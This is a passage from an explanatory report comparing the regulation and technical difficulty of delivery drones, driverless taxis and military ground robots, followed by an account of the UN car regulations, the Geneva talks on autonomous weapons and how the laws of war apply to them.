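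The gap had begun to narrow by the autumn of 2016. The FAA stopped requiring a traditional pilot's licence to fly small commercial drones, and manufacturers no longer had to get each design approved. A few weeks later, the Department of Transportation published guidelines that claimed a larger federal role in how driverless cars operate. *U.S. Department of Robots?* predicted that the two systems would keep converging. To some extent they have, since both Waymo in California and Wing now expand by asking officials to approve new areas.

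The rules for drones were stricter in 2015 probably because drones entered a system built to protect aircraft carrying people. Difficulty alone can't explain the stricter rules, since flying was easier to automate than driving in both 2015 and 2026.

### Why flying is easier to automate than driving

A map of routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, along with satellite positioning and sometimes radar, supplies most of the information a drone needs for an ordinary flight. A driverless car needs a map too, but it must also track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and estimate where each will be in the next few seconds. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) makes this comparison in a chapter first published in 2017 and concludes that drone navigation is relatively straightforward because drones have mature sensors and meet few obstacles, which leaves little uncertainty.

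Driverless cars need to predict what pedestrians will do. Someone walking at 3 mph covers about 13 feet in three seconds, enough to step off the kerb and cross a traffic lane. In the same time, a car doing 30 mph travels 132 feet. If the car stayed clear of everywhere pedestrians could reach, it would hardly move on a busy street. It has to predict which people will probably stay on the pavement, and its predictions will sometimes be wrong. A drone 200 feet up doesn't need such predictions to avoid buildings and trees, because it can keep a fixed distance from them.

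| | Delivery drone | Driverless taxi | Military ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Few at cruising height, mostly fixed | Many, often moving and a few feet away | Ditches, mud, rocks, and vegetation that may hide any of them |
| Other people | Mainly pilots of low-flying aircraft | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | Friendly troops, civilians, and an enemy who may set traps |
| Maps | Buildings and masts change slowly | Roadworks can make lane maps wrong | Shelling or rain can change a route overnight |
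| After a failure | Land somewhere clear | Stop, ideally out of traffic | Stop, perhaps within the enemy's range |

Handling a failure is the one task that can be harder for a drone than for a car. A car can stop where it is, although it may block the street, but a drone has to find somewhere to land before its battery runs out. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information* warns that a drone sent home after losing contact may fly over people or endanger other aircraft.

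A small drone will usually do less damage than a car, however. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times its speed squared. For a 25-kilogram drone (about 55 pounds) at 60 mph, and a two-tonne car at 30 mph:

½ × 25 × 27² ≈ 9,100 joules, and ½ × 2,000 × 13.4² ≈ 180,000 joules.

At half the drone's speed, the car carries about 20 times as much kinetic energy. The drone could still kill somebody, but it spends most of its flight far from anyone it could hit. Part 108 would narrow the difference in energy by allowing drones of up to 600 kilograms.

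Being in the air simplifies a strike drone's navigation but not its choice of target. In 2017, Chatham House judged that identifying a specific truck with specific people in it, with enough certainty to attack, was "multiple orders of magnitude" harder than telling a car from a bicycle at close range. It thought drones were still several years from being able to make that decision. Russia's V2U drone probably makes it now, though perhaps not well.

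### Congress's goal and the desert races

In October 2000 Congress set a goal for a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed by 2010. The same law set a goal for a third of ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015. The law's wording was "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so the vehicles didn't have to drive themselves.

The armed forces missed both goals, but they made much more progress in the air than on the ground. By early 2012 nearly a third of the Pentagon's aircraft were uncrewed, according to the Congressional Research Service. That share overstates their role, since most were small Ravens that soldiers launch by hand, but larger Predators and Reapers were also flying surveillance missions and attacking targets. The army had thousands of small ground robots, which soldiers steered from a short distance away for jobs such as bomb disposal, but in 2015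 it still had no fleet of uncrewed combat vehicles.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to speed up work on ground vehicles by offering prizes. Its first race, in March 2004, was set on a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Vehicles could have no driver on board and no remote control. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, averaging about 19 mph.

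This was rapid progress, but on a simplified task. DARPA gave each team a list of coordinates that marked the route, kept ordinary traffic away, and could pause a vehicle to keep it from hitting another. The vehicles had to find the track and avoid rocks and ditches, but they didn't have to predict what a cyclist would do. A third contest, held on a closed air base in 2007, added other traffic and road rules.

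Driverless taxis descend directly from these races. In 2009 Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started the Google driverless car project that became Waymo, and engineers from other teams joined it. By 2017, Chatham House was warning that expertise in autonomous systems was moving from the military to commercial companies. The Pentagon had paid for the races to get vehicles that could drive themselves in war. The army did not have to worry about permits or civilian lawsuits, but the first large driverless service carried paying passengers in Phoenix.

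### The Army's robotic combat vehicle

The US Army's most recent large attempt was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed machine meant to scout ahead of crewed tanks and draw the enemy's fire. In a 2020 trial in Colorado, soldiers inside modified armoured vehicles controlled converted troop carriers by radio. People still had to drive each robot and operate its equipment, so using the robots moved soldiers out of the most dangerous place but saved little labour.

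In 2023 the Army chose four companies to build prototypes of a light version. It stopped the programme in May 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation, before any vehicle had entered regular service. Officials still wanted ground robots but objected to paying millions of dollars for one that a cheap drone could destroy. Later that year the Army paid three smaller companies, Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI, to fit self-driving software to light infantry trucks it already owned.

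Cost therefore seems to have been the immediate reason for the cancellation, but the driving was also difficult. An armoured vehicle has no lane markings to follow off-road. Its sensors have to distinguish tall grass, which it can drive through, from a tree stump in the grass. They also have to detect ditches, which are hard to see from a distance because the ground drops out of view. A human driver makes these judgements from experience and can get out to look.

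Directive 3000.09 doesn't require senior review for a vehicle that drives itself while a soldier chooses the targets, so it can't explain the slow progress of military ground vehicles.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has a stronger reason than the US Army to use ground robots, and it approves them quickly. Drones have made the roads near the front so dangerous that sending a robot can save several lives. Ukraine's robots bring ammunition and food to forward positions, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fire machine guns.

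Most of these robots still have a human driver, who steers remotely from a shelter by watching a video feed. Some can follow a series of points on a map or retrace their route if they lose contact. This is useful on an open track but is far less than a Waymo does on every trip.

Ground robots need autonomy more than aerial drones do, because hills, buildings and even thick vegetation block radio signals close to the ground, so robots lose contact with their operators more easily. Crews maintain the connection with satellite terminals, fibre-optic cables, or a drone that relays the signal from above. Ground robots are still not ahead in autonomy because their task is harder. Terminal guidance on an aerial drone has to work for only a few seconds, whereas a supply robot may have to cross several miles of craters and wreckage and arrive in working order.

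Ukrainian forces face the same enemy, the same jamming and much the same rules whether they use robots in the air or on the ground. The gap in autonomy between the two is therefore better evidence of how hard each is to automate than a comparison between a Ukrainian drone and an American taxi. The evidence is still imperfect, because a robot moving at walking pace is easier to steer over a delayed video link than a drone chasing a truck, so its operators may need autonomous software less.

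### Separating law from difficulty

Delivery drones give the stronger evidence that regulation limits where autonomous vehicles operate. They do an easier job than driverless taxis with less dangerous machines, yet the FAA approves their operating areas one by one across the whole country, while Florida lets Waymo choose its own. If only the difficulty of the task mattered, drone delivery should have become common before driverless taxis. Difficulty better explains the limits on military ground vehicles, because armies could use them without a civilian licence and still mostly haven't managed to make them drive themselves in combat.

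Both cases have other explanations. A driverless taxi saves a driver's wage on every trip, but a delivery drone usually carries one small order and competes with a van that carries dozens. Demand for drone delivery might have grown slowly under any rules. The wait for Part 108 also reflects a technical problem, since companies still have no cheap, reliable way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

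Military buyers may have preferred crewed vehicles. Chatham House describes similar resistance to uncrewed aircraft, where the technology was more mature. The Navy redirected its X-47, intended as an autonomous combat aircraft, to refuelling other planes despite successful trials at sea. The Air Force considered restarting production of the crewed F-22, which cost about $68,000 an hour to fly, compared with less than $4,000 for a Predator drone. Armies may also have neglected ground robots because aerial drones could do some of the same work more cheaply.

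The cases also influence one another. Waymo's engineers learned from a military contest, and the Army now buys software from companies that draw on civilian research. With only one example in each cell of the grid, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from law and how much from difficulty. The examples can only rule out the simplest versions of each explanation. The Army lacks self-driving combat vehicles despite light regulation, and delivery drone companies had to seek approval before serving another town even though their drones fly in open air.

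## UN rules for cars and treaty talks on weapons

Most of the rules described so far come from individual countries, but governments also negotiate common rules for driverless cars and autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. The car talks have produced binding technical regulations. After more than a decade of weapons talks, governments agreed in November 2026 to keep drafting until 2028.

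### How WP.29 makes rules for cars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but non-European countries such as Japan and Australia also take part. It makes rules under two treaties.

The older treaty, from 1958, relies on type approval, in which a government authority checks a new model before the maker can sell it. Members adopt new UN Regulations for parts such as brakes and lights by a four-fifths vote. A country can opt out of a regulation, but countries that apply it must accept one another's approvals, so if Germany has approved a car's brakes, Japan can't demand a second test.

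The United States doesn't fit this system because American carmakers certify their own cars. It is party to a second treaty, from 1998, that produces Global Technical Regulations. These set technical requirements but let each country enforce them in its own way. A country that votes for a regulation must start its national process for adopting it, but can still decide against adoption. In the United States, NHTSA would propose a federal standard and invite public comment.

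### Regulation 157 and the global regulation

Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature. The car may drive itself on roads that keep out pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited speed to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

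After signalling the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop. At 130 km/h it covers about 360 metres in that time, and the software must keep driving safely throughout. The car must also record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over, which helps investigators establish whether the driver or the system was in control before a crash. The regulation doesn't cover driverless taxis, because it requires somebody in the driver's seat.

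A broader regulation would cover them. In January 2026, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft for automated driving systems in general, with parallel versions for the two treaties. WP.29 planned to vote on it that June. If WP.29 adopted the version for the 1958 treaty then, the regulation should take effect in early 2027.

The draft would hold the software to the standard of a competent and careful human driver. No authority can test every situation a car might meet, so the draft combines several kinds of evidence. The maker writes a safety case, and auditors examine how the company finds hazards, tests software changes and learns from mistakes. Testers check some of the maker's claims on a track and on public roads. Once the cars are in use, the company must monitor them and report serious incidents, so approval also depends partly on how the cars perform in service.

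The audit would be hard to fit into American self-certification. Even under the SELF DRIVE Act, NHTSA would see a maker's safety case only if the agency requested it.

The regulation wouldn't abolish service areas, even in countries that apply it in full. It covers vehicle approval, while national and local authorities still decide who may run a taxi service and where. Transport for London, for example, could refuse a car that had passed every UN test.

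### The weapons convention and its expert group

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. Most of its restrictions are in five protocols, on subjects such as landmines and incendiary weapons, and each protocol binds only the countries that join it. One, from 1995, banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

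Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" could mean anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

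### What the experts agreed

The report contains the first description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that the whole group has accepted. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in a session transcribed by the United Nations that a weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. A weapon doesn't count if it attacks only a "specific group of targets" that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, but it does if people have named only a class of target and the weapon decides which members to attack.

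The UN description is close to the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and is just as hard to apply to a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. But the Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use, while the UN description depends on capability. Anduril's Altius, which could be autonomous but reportedly isn't used that way, would therefore probably count as autonomous under the UN description and semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules.

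The experts also agreed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and they listed measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. They disagreed about whether this added anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that the chair had moved human control from an earlier draft's section on existing law to a section on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Türkiye accepted the final report only on the understanding that its references to control created no new legal standard and didn't require constant human control of a weapon.

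Negotiators dropped several safeguards in the last hours of the talks. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a Washington Post investigation, based on anonymous sources, which found that American and Russian diplomats led the removal of requirements that the weapons be "predictable and reliable" and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Each country reportedly brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

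Public statements support part of this account. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of talks the following week, Austria complains that important paragraphs were deleted after last-minute demands from "a few delegations". Brazil regrets that the text lost language on reliability, predictability and traceability that had been in every earlier version. Neither country named those responsible, but Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, also blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

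According to the Post, the deleted clauses resembled parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States can't have objected simply because such requirements were impossible to meet. It may have wanted to keep them voluntary, or to avoid committing to them while the Pentagon rewrote the directive.

### The case for a treaty and the case against

Countries that want a treaty generally favour a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for decisions made by people. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret its duties differently. New Zealand argues that a binding treaty would create lasting shared standards.

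Russia replies that existing law applies in full and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts the need for human control but wants each country to decide what form it takes. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that attacks cause. The United States wants more work on how existing rules apply, along with voluntary exchanges about what countries do in practice. India warns against stigmatising a technology that also has legitimate uses.

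Governments that say existing law is enough should be able to explain how their weapons comply with it, but many of the relevant details are secret. Supporters of a treaty have sometimes proposed bans that repeat current law. For example, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from that December, prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon. The clauses on reliability and human review would have added more practical detail, but they were removed.

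### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can't make binding law on weapons, but no country has a veto there, so its votes show how isolated the opponents are.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

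The First Committee handles disarmament, and every UN member has a seat on it. Løvold reports that the five votes against in October 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted in favour in 2023 and 2024. It switched sides after a change of administration, but the resolutions had also become more demanding. The first asked mainly for a report on countries' views, and the latest called for negotiations.

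The resolution referred only to "an instrument", so countries that voted for it don't necessarily support a treaty. Automated Decision Research, which monitors countries' positions for the campaign, counted 130 in favour of a binding instrument by September 2026. It found 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, but the consensus rule requires more than a majority.

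### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the convention's members had to decide on next steps at a conference from 16 to 20 November. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
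|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

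Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Much of this happened in private, and Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. But other reports describe the same outcome. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

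The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, accepted that people could view the outcome positively or negatively. Work on a text will continue and could still lead to a protocol, but Russia or the United States can block that in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

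Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Singapore doubts this would work, because a treaty without the countries that build the weapons would "hardly be considered effective". The landmine treaty's record supports both views. Its members destroyed tens of millions of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they wanted mines to defend their borders.

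### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private company runs them. If a firm sells the same recognition software for military drones and for security cameras in shops, the Act can still apply to the cameras.

The exclusion has a legal basis, since the EU's founding treaties leave national security to its member countries. The Act's preamble adds that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but the talks in Geneva have not produced specific rules.

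The Act also leaves most technical requirements for cars to Europe's vehicle type-approval law, which draws heavily on WP.29's regulations. No comparable European body approves weapons, so the exclusion leaves control mainly with each country's defence ministry.

### Why agreement came more easily for cars

Carmakers want common rules because they can then sell one design in many countries without repeating the tests, and they send engineers to help write the regulations. A government also gives up little by adopting a UN Regulation, because if another country ignores the rule, that country's own residents bear most of the risk.

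A country that honors a promise to give up drones that choose their own targets may lose battles to an enemy that secretly keeps them. This is the arms race argument against limits. Made-up scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best) show how the two problems differ for a single country.

| Country's choice | Other country accepts | Other country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a common car standard | 3 | 1 |
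| Refuse a common car standard | 2 | 1 |
| Accept limits on weapons | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse limits on weapons | 4 | 1 |

Accepting the car standard never leaves a country worse off. The weapons case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which refusing gives each country a higher score whatever its rival does. So both refuse and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had accepted.

The usual solution is to make sure that a country that cheats ends up worse off. Suppose the scores are annual and both countries have accepted limits. A country that cheats gains a point each year until its rival notices and abandons the limits too. From then on, the cheating country loses two points a year. Its losses cancel its gains within six months if the rival notices after one year, but take five years to do so if the rival notices after ten.

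Autonomy is unusually hard to detect. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one from one day to the next. Even with wreckage to examine, investigators have struggled to establish whether Russia's V2U drone chooses its own targets. Türkiye has insisted that nothing in the experts' report should oblige countries to share source code or training data, and inspection would be even harder without them.

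The arms race argument explains why a country wouldn't accept limits alone, but it explains less well why Russia and the United States resisted even negotiating limits that could bind both of them. The consensus rule doesn't fully explain the failure either, since Global Technical Regulations for cars also need consensus. A weapons protocol, like a car regulation, binds only the countries that accept it, so the two powers could have let the majority write one and stayed out. They may have feared that even a treaty they hadn't signed would stigmatise their weapons, put pressure on allies and suppliers, or gradually influence the law that applies to everyone.

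### What the law of armed conflict already requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a weapon that endangers fewer civilians.

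Many of the detailed rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it, but the United States and Türkiye are not. The basic duties of distinction and proportionality still bind all countries under customary international law. The protocol requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. Each country conducts its own review and needn't publish the result, whereas countries in the 1958 car treaty accept each other's approvals because they have agreed on the tests.

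These rules get harder to apply as the time between a person's decision and the explosion grows. Suppose a commander sees that an area is free of civilians and sends a drone to hunt for tanks there. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one has arrived after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/120). That is about 4% after 5 minutes, 15% after 20 and 39% after an hour. Proportionality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect, so a judgement that was sound for a five-minute search may be reckless for an hour-long one. A treaty could set a maximum time, which existing law does not do.

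Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Once a drone has lost its link, its operator can't do this, so the attack will be cancelled only if the drone's software can detect the mistake. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody chose. A searching drone may find its target long after anyone last checked the area.

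The hardest cases involve people. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and software has to recognise this from a gesture or from how someone is lying. The ICRC (2026) therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A family car becomes a lawful target only when soldiers use it. Both armies in Ukraine carry many of their troops in civilian vehicles, so the second rule would bar autonomous drones from attacking many lawful targets. It would also mean that software doesn't have to judge whether a civilian vehicle is in military use, which is one of the distinctions it is least able to make.
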